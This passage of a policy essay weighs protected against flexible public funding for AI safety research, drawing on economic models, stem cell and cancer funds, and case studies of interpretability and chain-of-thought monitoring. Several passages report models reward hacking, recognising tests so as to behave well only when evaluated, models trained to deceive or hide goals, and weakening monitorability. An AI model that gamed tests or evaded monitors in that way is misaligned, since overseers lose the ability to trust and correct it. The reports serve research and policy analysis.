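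Moving money from one subject to another is different, because the law can add an obstacle to the ordinary political one. NIH and Congress kept the AIDS share long after its first justification had weakened, but once they wanted to end it, they only had to leave a passage out of one budget. California's legislators would need a supermajority to move money out of CIRM's brain earmark, and they could not move Proposition 38's money to another subject at all.

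Time limits, by contrast, force supporters to make the case for funding again. CIRM had to go back to the voters after about 15 years, when its first bonds ran out. The AIDS share lasted longer, partly because it had no time limit.

The claim that unprotected money would have moved sooner is therefore weak for research methods and stronger for research subjects. Even for subjects, it holds only if politicians follow the science. They waited about two decades to do so in the AIDS case, and in 2025 they acted immediately but for their own reasons, not scientific ones.

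## When is protection worth the loss of flexibility?

The last premise of the lock-in argument concerns whether a fund loses more by lagging behind its field than it gains from steady support. This depends mainly on how quickly the field changes and how likely politicians are to cut an unprotected budget. In an illustrative model, a rigid ten-year fund does better than a yearly budget if its founding agenda has less than about a 22 per cent chance of becoming obsolete each year. A protected fund that resets its agenda every three years does better than either, except in fields that change very slowly or extremely fast.

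### A floor, with freedom above it

Economists have studied the same trade-off in household saving. A worker who expects to overspend may want to force herself to save, but she also wants room to respond to an illness or a lost job. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out which choices she should leave open. A state that funds research is in a similar position, with research in place of savings.

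Suppose a government divides a fixed sum between present needs, c, and research, k. Only the government of the day knows how urgent present needs are, a quantity called θ. Citizens want it to maximise

θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the benefits of each kind of spending. The government is tempted by the present, so it maximises

θU(c) + βW(k)

with β below 1. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation to raid research. If outsiders could verify θ, a rule could prescribe the right spending for each value. Since they can't, the rule can only remove options.

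A tempted government with need θ spends like an untempted one with need θ/β. If needs range from 0.5 to 1.5 and β is 0.8, a government with a real need of 1.3 spends as if its need were about 1.6. Even the largest real need would not justify that much, so citizens lose nothing by forbidding it. The best rule is stricter than this, and if all values of θ are equally likely, the paper's formula sets a minimum for research that binds whenever need is above 1, its average. Governments with smaller needs may choose freely above the minimum. If β is 0.9, the minimum is lower and binds only when need is above about 1.23, roughly a quarter of the time.

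Amador and his co-authors proved that the best rule always includes some minimum, and that it consists only of that minimum if very urgent needs don't become rare too abruptly. They also applied the result to fiscal constitutions, where the government is tempted to overspend and the best rule includes a cap.

For a research fund, this supports guaranteeing the amount of funding but not fixing the methods in advance, because full flexibility is best when the person deciding later has no bias. Founders should therefore restrict a later decision only if they distrust whoever will make it. They have clear reason to distrust legislators who are short of money, but not a board that wants good science, unless grantees have captured it.

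Founders also cannot list every discovery in advance, just as fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency (Halac and Yared, 2014). *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* offers a partial solution, an audit that reveals what the better-informed party knows. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The agent may act freely within the limit, or request an audit and then take whatever action the facts justify. A research fund's board could depart from its founding priorities once outside experts had confirmed that the field had changed.

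### Political risk and gridlock

*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) models two parties that disagree about how much to spend on a public good. Each period, one of them, picked at random, makes a proposal, which passes only if the other agrees. Discretionary money falls to zero unless they renew it, while mandatory money continues at the same level until they change it.

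If all the money is discretionary, spending depends on who makes the proposal, which is political risk. If it is all mandatory, spending either carries the same risk or stays at its old level after conditions change, which is gridlock. Over two periods, the parties can avoid both by combining the two kinds of money, provided they can make temporary cuts. Over longer periods, they need sunset clauses with well-chosen dates, or rules that tie spending to measurable conditions. The United States has such a rule for unemployment benefits, which last longer when unemployment is high.

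The parties in this model always reach a deal that leaves both better off than no funding would. Real politicians may fail to reach one, so anyone designing a review has to allow for the chance that the fund will not survive it.

### The price of closing an option

Committing to a purpose also gives up the chance to decide later. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability.

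At 10 per cent interest, the factory's output is worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. A firm that waits will build only if the price rises, when the factory will be worth $1,650. Its expected gain in today's money is

0.5 × (1,650 − 800) / 1.1 = $386

The right to wait is therefore worth $86, and the firm gives it up by building at once. Dixit and Pindyck, whose 1994 book set out the theory in detail, count this lost option value as part of the cost of investing.

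Founders who commit ten years of funding to one method give up this kind of option. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting has value when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and more information will arrive in the meantime. A rule that fixes a method in a young field meets all three conditions.

Sometimes, though, the only way to get the information is to do the work. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, describes a project whose first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that this completes it, and an even chance that it needs another $4. Completion pays $2.80, less than the average cost of $3. But the firm can give up if it turns out to need the second phase, so starting has an expected gain of

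0.5 × 2.80 − 1 = $0.40

When a firm can learn only by doing the work, it gains no information by waiting. Much research is like this, which is a reason to start early and keep the right to stop. Other information comes from outside, as the discovery of iPS cells in Kyoto did for California's stem cell program, and a fund can act on it only if it still has money to redirect.

A scientist's training is an irreversible investment too. Pindyck (1990) argues that stability and credibility may do more to encourage investment than tax incentives or interest rates. Option value is therefore a reason to guarantee funding while keeping the research agenda open.

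### Three funds over ten years

A simple model can put these considerations together. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates for any real fund.

A fund spends 1 unit a year for 10 years. The founding agenda is live in the first year and has a chance h of dying after each year. A unit is worth 1 if spent on a live agenda and r = 0.4 if spent on a dead one.

**Rigid protected fund.** Nobody can cut this fund or change its agenda. In year t the agenda is still alive with probability (1 − h)^(t−1), so the expected value of that year's spending is

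r + (1 − r)(1 − h)^(t−1)

Adding up the ten years gives

10r + (1 − r) · [1 − (1 − h)^10] / h

In a slow field, with h = 0.05, the fraction at the end equals 8.03, which is the average number of years out of ten that the agenda is alive, so the fund is worth 4 + 0.6 × 8.03 = 8.82. In a fast field, with h = 0.30, the agenda is alive for only 3.24 years on average, and the fund is worth 5.94.

**Yearly budget.** This money always follows the field, so each unit is worth 1, but after each year there is a chance q = 0.1 that politicians cut it for good. It is worth

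[1 − (1 − q)^10] / q = 6.51

whatever the value of h.

**Reviewed protected fund.** This fund is safe between reviews. It adopts a live agenda in years 4, 7 and 10, but at each review there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the fund. Three years of spending after a reset are worth

3r + (1 − r) · [1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)²]

which is 2.91 in the slow field and 2.51 in the fast one. The fund reaches its second three-year period with probability 0.9, its third with probability 0.81 and its final year with probability 0.729. In total it is worth 2.91 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 = 8.62 in the slow field. The same sum gives 7.54 in the fast field.

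| Chance that the agenda dies each year | Rigid fund | Reviewed fund | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.82 | 8.62 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 7.91 | 8.39 | 6.51 |
| 20% | 6.68 | 7.95 | 6.51 |
| 30% | 5.94 | 7.54 | 6.51 |

The rigid fund and the yearly budget do equally well when h is about 0.22, meaning an agenda lasts four or five years on average. The reviewed fund does better than both when h is between about 0.06 and 0.60. The rigid fund is best below that range, and the yearly budget is best above it.

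Reviews lower the value of the fund in a slow field and raise it in a fast one. In the slow field, fresh agendas add 0.92 to the fund's value, but the risk of losing the fund subtracts 1.12. In the fast field, fresh agendas add 2.60 and the risk subtracts 1.00. The benefit is nearly three times as large in the fast field, while the loss is about the same.

The result against reviews in the slow field is sensitive to the risk at each review. If that risk were below about 8 per cent, the reviewed fund would win there too. In the fast field, the reviewed fund stays ahead of the rigid fund until the risk reaches about 29 per cent, and ahead of the yearly budget until about 22 per cent. The choice between a rigid fund and a reviewed one therefore depends heavily on how fast AI safety agendas change.

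### How risky is a yearly budget?

A 10 per cent yearly chance of permanent loss is probably too high for an ordinary programme. In its first ten years, a US federal programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of "mutating or dying", according to the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who described research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The chance of outright loss is lower still, because some of those programmes survive in another form.

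If q is 0.05, the yearly budget is worth 8.03 instead of 6.51. The rigid fund then beats the yearly budget only if h is below about 0.09. If reviews are as risky as before, the reviewed fund beats the yearly budget only if h is below about 0.18. If reviews also become half as risky, the reviewed fund and the yearly budget are worth the same in the fast field.

Protection is therefore worth much less to a field with steady political support, such as AIDS research, than to a disputed field, such as one that lost its NIH grants in 2025.

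The danger also varies over time. Howell and Berry examined all 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003 and found that cuts, changes and closures were more common when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The model spreads the risk evenly over the years, but a real fund would face more of it at a review soon after control of Congress changed.

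### Simplifications and their effects

Yearly budgets follow their fields imperfectly, as NIH's record shows, which strengthens the case for protection. If a yearly budget captured only 90 per cent of the value of following the field, it would be worth 5.86, slightly less than the rigid fund even in the fast field.

The rigid fund is also less flexible than most real funds, including CIRM, which again makes protection look worse than it is. Old investments may keep more of their value than r = 0.4 implies, as CIRM's cell laboratories probably did when iPS cells arrived. With r = 0.7, the rigid fund would be worth 7.97 in the fast field, well above the yearly budget and a little below the reviewed fund's 8.20.

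Partial cuts have the opposite effect. Legislators often trim a programme instead of ending it. If each cut halved the yearly budget instead of abolishing it, the budget would again be worth 8.03. For the same reason, a review that could only shrink a protected fund would reduce its value less than one that could end it.

Politicians may also restore the money later. If a yearly budget had a one-in-four chance of returning each year after being cut, it would be worth 7.95. That figure overstates the benefit, because some researchers who leave during a gap don't come back.

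The model leaves out the cost of moving researchers to a new agenda, and including it would favour the rigid fund. In the fast field, each change of agenda would have to cost about a full year's spending to cancel the reviewed fund's advantage over the rigid one. Changes between neighbouring methods probably cost much less, but a move into a distant discipline could cost more. A yearly budget that followed every change in the field would incur these costs more often than a fund that changed agenda only at its reviews.

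## How fast do AI safety agendas change, and could today's funds follow?

Methods in AI safety research can lose their priority or usefulness within about a year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made one method its main focus in April 2024 and put it aside in 2025. In July 2025, researchers from most of the leading laboratories urged developers to protect another method, and 14 months later OpenAI reported that its newest model had weakened it. The questions behind these methods have lasted much longer. Britain's public funds for AI safety could follow such changes because they choose topics separately for each grant round. However, they are small and commit little money beyond the next round.

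### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. To find out what the numbers represent, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites each list x as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers train it to minimise

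‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards an accurate copy x̂ of the original list. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, more strongly if λ is larger. Researchers hoped that each nonzero entry would match a concept people recognise.

In April 2024 the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The following year Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical job, spotting users who ask a model for something harmful. Some users disguise such requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

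The competing method was a linear probe, which is older and far simpler. It learns a single set of weights w from labelled examples and gives each prompt the score w · x + b. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the detectors had never seen. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking only for synonyms of words in a dangerous text.

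The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one dictionary entry could not fit the training prompts at all. A detector that used about 20 could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's copy x̂ in place of x, so the copy seems to lose information that matters for the task.

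The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be harder to mislead with accidental patterns. The autoencoders did help the team find one such pattern in the training data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team removed this difference, which may have kept the linear probes from learning it and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

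Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change course. But other groups had reported disappointing results on different tasks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding flaws in a dataset. That study is not fully independent, because two people worked on both it and the DeepMind tests. The DeepMind team stopped most basic research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment", kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

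A company team can make such a decision in a meeting, but a university group that had won a three-year grant in April 2024 to scale up sparse autoencoders would have been committed to that work until 2027.

### Why DeepMind's team changed its aims

At the end of 2025 the team restated its aims more broadly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives three reasons why the team had dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. More capable models had made it possible to study new questions experimentally. Progress toward that goal had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and in that of others. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting over many steps in complicated settings.

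The team also blamed its own way of measuring progress. For much of 2024 it had judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations using few entries, but nobody knew how to tell from that score whether the method was useful. The researchers write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they learned little about the method's promise in the first six months after Anthropic's paper *Towards Monosemanticity* popularized it. They now try to test each idea early on a "proxy task", a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, and aim to drop any direction that shows no sign of working within two weeks.

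Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations linked to that recognition and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler technique.

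One commenter objected that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. The team had anticipated this in an appendix to its post. It agreed that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did. It also accepted that work on new model architectures needs longer than two weeks. The two-week rule would be a bigger problem for a public fund, since outsiders need time to hire people and get access to computers. The rule would also favour quick results, much as CIRM's four-year deadline favoured older kinds of cell.

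Another commenter, who had doubted this branch of interpretability for years, complained that it had dominated for too long and that its failure had been "entirely foreseeable". The branch had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025. If a legislature had earmarked money for it in 2024, those researchers would have had good reason to defend the earmark. No such earmark existed, and Nanda described the change himself in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) and asked other researchers to follow.

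The team needed little retraining to change its aims. It argued that its members' skills and tools were useful for other safety problems, and moved on to comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. These are short moves, the kind that studies of pivoting found set researchers back least.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team would first build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The company promised the effort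 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

The plan fixed the team's goal but left its methods open. OpenAI expected the research priorities to "evolve substantially" and to include entirely new areas. By the standards of earlier sections, this was a sensible design because it set an amount and a lifespan and let the priorities change with the science.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI replied that it was integrating the work more closely with its other research (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theories about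 how to make future ones safe.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received close to that share. It got an ordinary allocation, reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. Most of these sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the company's staff forced Altman's return. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

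The promise was also hard to interpret. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of it in the final year. The promise covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips.

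Nobody in this dispute said that the team's questions had been answered or that its methods had failed. Priorities changed because the company's leaders could take the resources back, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted for any promise that nothing enforces. The case gives founders a reason to protect a fund's amount and lifespan, but not to lock in its methods.

OpenAI has reorganised its other safety work several times since. In September 2024 it created a team to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Early in 2026 it disbanded the team and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic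 model risks* (2026), OpenAI denies this but does not dispute that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity and biological risks.

The company again gave integration as its reason. Brockman said the change would connect safety more deeply with research and model development, according to Calcalist. This reasoning has some merit, because colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But integrated safety work has no budget of its own, so outsiders cannot tell when it shrinks.

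### Monitoring written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, usually in ordinary language, before they answer. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this chain of thought and flag signs that the reasoning model intends to misbehave.

In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called on developers to study this opportunity and avoid destroying it. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They thought a monitor could learn something from the text for two reasons:

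- **Necessity.** Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture, in which information passes upwards through a stack of layers. The only way to carry a result from a late layer back to an early one is to write it down and read it again. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text.
- **Propensity.** Models often write their reasoning down even when they could manage without it. Some that cheated in tests had written phrases like "Let's hack" first.

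Assurance is stronger when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, because it cannot choose to skip the writing. But the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions might need little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also listed ways developers could lose the opportunity. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its working readable. Training the working directly, to make it shorter or more polite, might make it less honest. Training on the final answers could affect the working indirectly. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything down.

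At first the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. It found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable", and that reading their reasoning worked better than reading only their actions and answers in almost every setting. Monitorability did not fall much during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though it might in a much larger one. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, took up the subject in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

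Within a year, the outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning had worsened. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it and that researchers need ways to audit models that go beyond their written reasoning. In November, Pachocki and a team of OpenAI researchers (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models would become harder to monitor this way as they grew more intelligent. The team measured two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability: reasoning without written steps, and control over what the model writes. Better-trained base models and some changes of architecture improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues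 (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Researchers responded by trying to repair the method. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning C is informative about its output Y. They measure this by the mutual information

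I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The reward needs no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. They have yet to show that it works on the largest models.

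This example shows how a sensible priority could become a harmful rule. In 2025 many researchers wanted developers to avoid training the chain of thought directly. A fund whose charter turned that advice into a condition might have been unable to pay for Bakker and Anwar's work a year later. Korbak and colleagues warned that firm commitments to preserve written reasoning in its current form could hinder better safety methods. A commenter on a forum copy of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* expected the advice to need revising within a few years, and thought such commitments should include legitimate ways to change them, even though this would weaken them somewhat.

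AI safety also differs from stem cell research because the object of study itself changes. CIRM's founders could not foresee iPS cells, but embryonic cells behaved the same way after 2006 as before. In AI safety, nobody who writes a fund's purpose can prevent developers from altering the models, and a method that had worked on one generation worked less well on the next.

### Lines of work that lasted

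These cases overstate the pace of change because they include only work that changed. Other lines of work have held up well. Linear probes beat the newer method that many hoped would improve on them, and Smith and colleagues suggested using probes to monitor leading models with little compute. DeepMind's team also says that superposition has stayed relevant for years across architectures. Superposition is the way models pack more concepts into their activations than they have separate places for.

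Two parts of OpenAI's 2023 plan continued after the team ended. The first was to train misaligned models on purpose and check whether researchers could catch the problem. DeepMind's team later praised an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and colleagues tried to find it, and Bakker and Anwar used models with deliberately damaged reasoning in 2026. The second was to use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems. Monitors that read chains of thought do this, and in December 2025 OpenAI tested how well weaker models could oversee a stronger one.

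The basic questions have barely changed. In 2023 OpenAI asked how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Britain's first public fund for alignment research, described below, now asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

How fast a fund's priorities go out of date depends on whether it names specific methods or research questions. The two technical cases suggest that a specific method stays a leading priority for 12 to 18 months. If so, its chance of losing that place in a given year is well over half, far above the roughly 22 per cent at which a rigid fund stops beating a yearly budget. Two cases from a few large companies can't support a precise figure, and a method that loses its place may still be useful, as sparse autoencoders are. The yearly chance looks much lower for a question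 such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

### Will agendas change faster?

AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves. OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on an automated researcher to do much of the alignment work. In 2026, according to TNW, Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the company's Preparedness team, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

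DeepMind's interpretability team also thinks AI as capable as people could plausibly arrive soon, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives this as a reason to prefer work with measurable results on today's models.

Faster experiments would not necessarily make agendas change faster. Choosing an agenda means judging which problems matter, and it is harder to check whether that judgment is right than whether an experiment worked. Organisations would still have to hire people, buy computing power and approve new plans.

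A founder does not have to settle this, because both possibilities are bad for a fund that names its methods. Agendas already change too fast for such a fund. If AI takes over much of the research within a few years, the work itself would be different for most of a ten-year fund's life. Grantees might need computing power more than salaries, as Leike's team did in 2023, so a charter that reserved most of the money for training people could go out of date even if its research questions did not. If people and organisations set the pace, the fund's own procedures may be the slowest part.

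### What today's funds promise

The UK government's AI Security Institute leads an international fund called the Alignment Project. The fund began in the summer of 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had announced its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

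Other contributors include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The project also offers computing power and, for start-ups, venture capital.

The same institute runs a smaller programme on what happens when AI becomes part of systems such as health care and energy. It made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each and plans larger awards later, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The table sets both programmes beside OpenAI's 2023 promise because it is the only commitment here with a stated length.

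| | Alignment Project | Systemic safety grants | OpenAI's superalignment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | £27 million by February 2026 | About £4 million | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 |
| Length | Round by round | Round by round | Four years promised, ten months delivered |
| Who sets priorities | The institute, with outside expert advisers | The institute | The team's leaders, but executives controlled the computing power |
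| How priorities can change | New research areas for each round | New call for each round | By the team's own decision |

None of the three funds specifies a method it must support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the Alignment Project's scope by the two broad questions about dangerous actions, so a sparse autoencoder project, a monitoring project and Bakker and Anwar's training method could all qualify. In *Grants*, the institute says its grants are designed for "adaptability".

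The fund can therefore change direction between rounds, but about half a year passed between the launch and the first awards. In that time, OpenAI reported that reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and DeepMind's team gave up its old aims. A grantee who planned a monitoring project in the summer of 2025 would have started work the following spring and read OpenAI's less encouraging report on GPT-6 Astra that autumn. Whether this matters depends on how freely grantees may revise their plans, because new rounds don't redirect money already awarded.

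The fund's weakness is that it gives researchers little assurance of future money. Its first £27 million is roughly 1 per cent of what California's voters gave CIRM in 2004, and no statute protects its amount or lifespan. A doctoral student deciding whether to spend a career on alignment can learn from it only that money was available in 2026, whereas stem cell biologists could expect ten years of funding under Proposition 71.

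Having many contributors helps a little, since no single government can end the whole programme by cutting its share. But some contributors are companies with an interest in the results. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic also contributes, so two developers are helping to fund research meant to make their own systems safe. The outside advisers, who include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, offer some protection against capture, but another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board.

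### When governments renamed their institutes

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Politicians made both changes because of the risks they wanted their institutes to be known for, not because of a discovery about which research worked. Both institutes depended on those politicians for money and staff.

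In Britain, the institute's research agenda changed less than its name. The institute launched the Alignment Project a few months later, and it now describes the work in terms of "safety and security risks" and threats to "our collective security". Researchers could still study misaligned AI by presenting it as a security problem. In the United States, the White House called for funding similar to the Alignment Project's a month after the renaming, according to Transformer.

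The change was more serious for a scientist working on bias, because her subject could lose its place at the institute without anyone showing that it mattered less. A broad purpose lets the institute follow new science without asking a legislature, but it also lets a minister redirect the institute just as quickly for other reasons. The British institute was little more than a year old when it was renamed, so a researcher who chose her subject when it opened had less time than a doctorate takes before the priorities changed.

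## Which devices let a protected fund change direction?

Founders who want to protect a fund without freezing its purpose can set expiry dates, require outside reviews, or let the fund's managers move money without a change in the law. Public funders in the United States, Australia and Germany have tried all three. Expiry dates have led to the most change when they applied to individual awards and nobody could postpone them. When legislators had to decide whether to end a whole agency, they usually kept it. At CIRM, outside reviewers had more influence on research priorities than on who sat on the board.

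### What an expiry date changes

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a permanent law and a temporary one may differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing, which matters because passing any bill is hard. Critics of a permanent law must get a repeal through both houses and past the president or governor. Supporters of a temporary law must get a renewal through the same steps to keep it past its end date. Elbridge Gerry made this argument in the first US Congress, during a debate on import duties, saying that without an end date the president or a single house could block a repeal.

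An end date on CIRM's founding priority could have mattered in California in 2008, when the governor vetoed a bill to loosen the rule on research outside that priority. If Proposition 71 had made the priority expire that year unless legislators renewed it, a veto could not have kept it in force.

Gersen traces two other benefits to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund an army for no more than two years at a time. Legislators would have to decide again whether they needed the army, using what they had learned since the last vote, and the opposition would have a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen thinks temporary laws work best against newly recognised risks, which lawmakers know little about at first. He had terrorism in mind, but the description also fits a young research field.

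Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every law and constitution should lapse after 19 years. James Madison replied that each deadline would bring lobbying and factional conflict. Gersen finds this objection less convincing than Madison's other one, that nobody can say when one generation ends and the next begins. But he accepts that deadlines give interest groups a chance to seek favours and legislators a chance to extract something in return. He also concedes that lawmakers may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

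Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process.

An end date for a whole fund removes the assurance that persuades people to enter a field, because a scientist who joins in the eighth year of ten cannot count on any support afterwards. Staff may also leave before the deadline, as they did at CIRM before voters renewed its money in 2020. If the end date applies only to one priority inside the fund, that priority's supporters must make their case again, but the fund keeps its money and lifespan even if they lose.

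### The Texas Sunset Act

Half of the US states passed some kind of sunset law after 1976. Under the Texas law, adopted in 1977, each agency ends on a set date unless legislators pass a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, describes the procedure in *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Commission staff study each agency before its end date and publish recommendations, the commission hears evidence in public, and the legislature decides whether to continue the agency. An agency that is not continued has up to a year to close.

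By September 2025 the commission had reviewed 603 agencies and programmes, of which Texas had abolished 42 and merged 54 into others. About 7 per cent of reviews led to abolition, a little below the 10 per cent risk per review in the illustrative model of three funds. But most of these bodies were nothing like a research fund, and many only issued licences. Reviews changed agencies much more often than they ended them, and since 2001 legislators have passed 80 per cent of the commission's proposed changes to the law. The commission compiled these figures itself, in a document that also advertises a return of $17 on every dollar it receives.

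Ending an agency may not end its work. In 2025 legislators passed neither of two bills to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, which closed on 1 September, but a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department and gave it a new end date in 2029.

### The Texas cancer institute

The Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas closely resembles CIRM. Voters approved it in 2007, with $3 billion in bonds to spend over ten years. Unlike Proposition 71, its founding law gave the institute an end date of 1 September 2021 (Texas Legislature).

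The institute's worst crisis came in 2012, nine years before that date. Its chief scientist, Alfred Gilman, resigned and publicly complained that managers were interfering in scientific review (BioCentury, *Texas revises CPRIT, moratorium continues*). In December the institute stopped awarding grants at the written request of Governor Rick Perry (Cossins, *Texas Cancer Agency Stops Grants*). State auditors then found that it had approved $56 million in grants without proper peer review (Texas Tribune, 2013).

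In 2013 legislators dissolved the institute's oversight committee and tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. They also required the chief executive to describe, in a sworn statement, the peer review behind each recommended grant. Perry and the leaders of both houses lifted the freeze on 30 October, according to the Texas Tribune. An investigation cleared the former committee members of criminal wrongdoing. The sunset date played no part in any of this, because elected officials already had power over the institute.

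As the date approached, officials at the institute asked for two more years because they expected to have about $150 million left to invest by 2020 (NBC DFW). The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 81* (2017) moved the end date to 2023 and the last day for awarding grants from August 2020 to August 2022. It passed the Senate 30 to 1 and the House 117 to 19. In 2019 voters approved another $3 billion. In 2021 legislators postponed the end date again, to 2029 (Texas Comptroller 2007, since updated).

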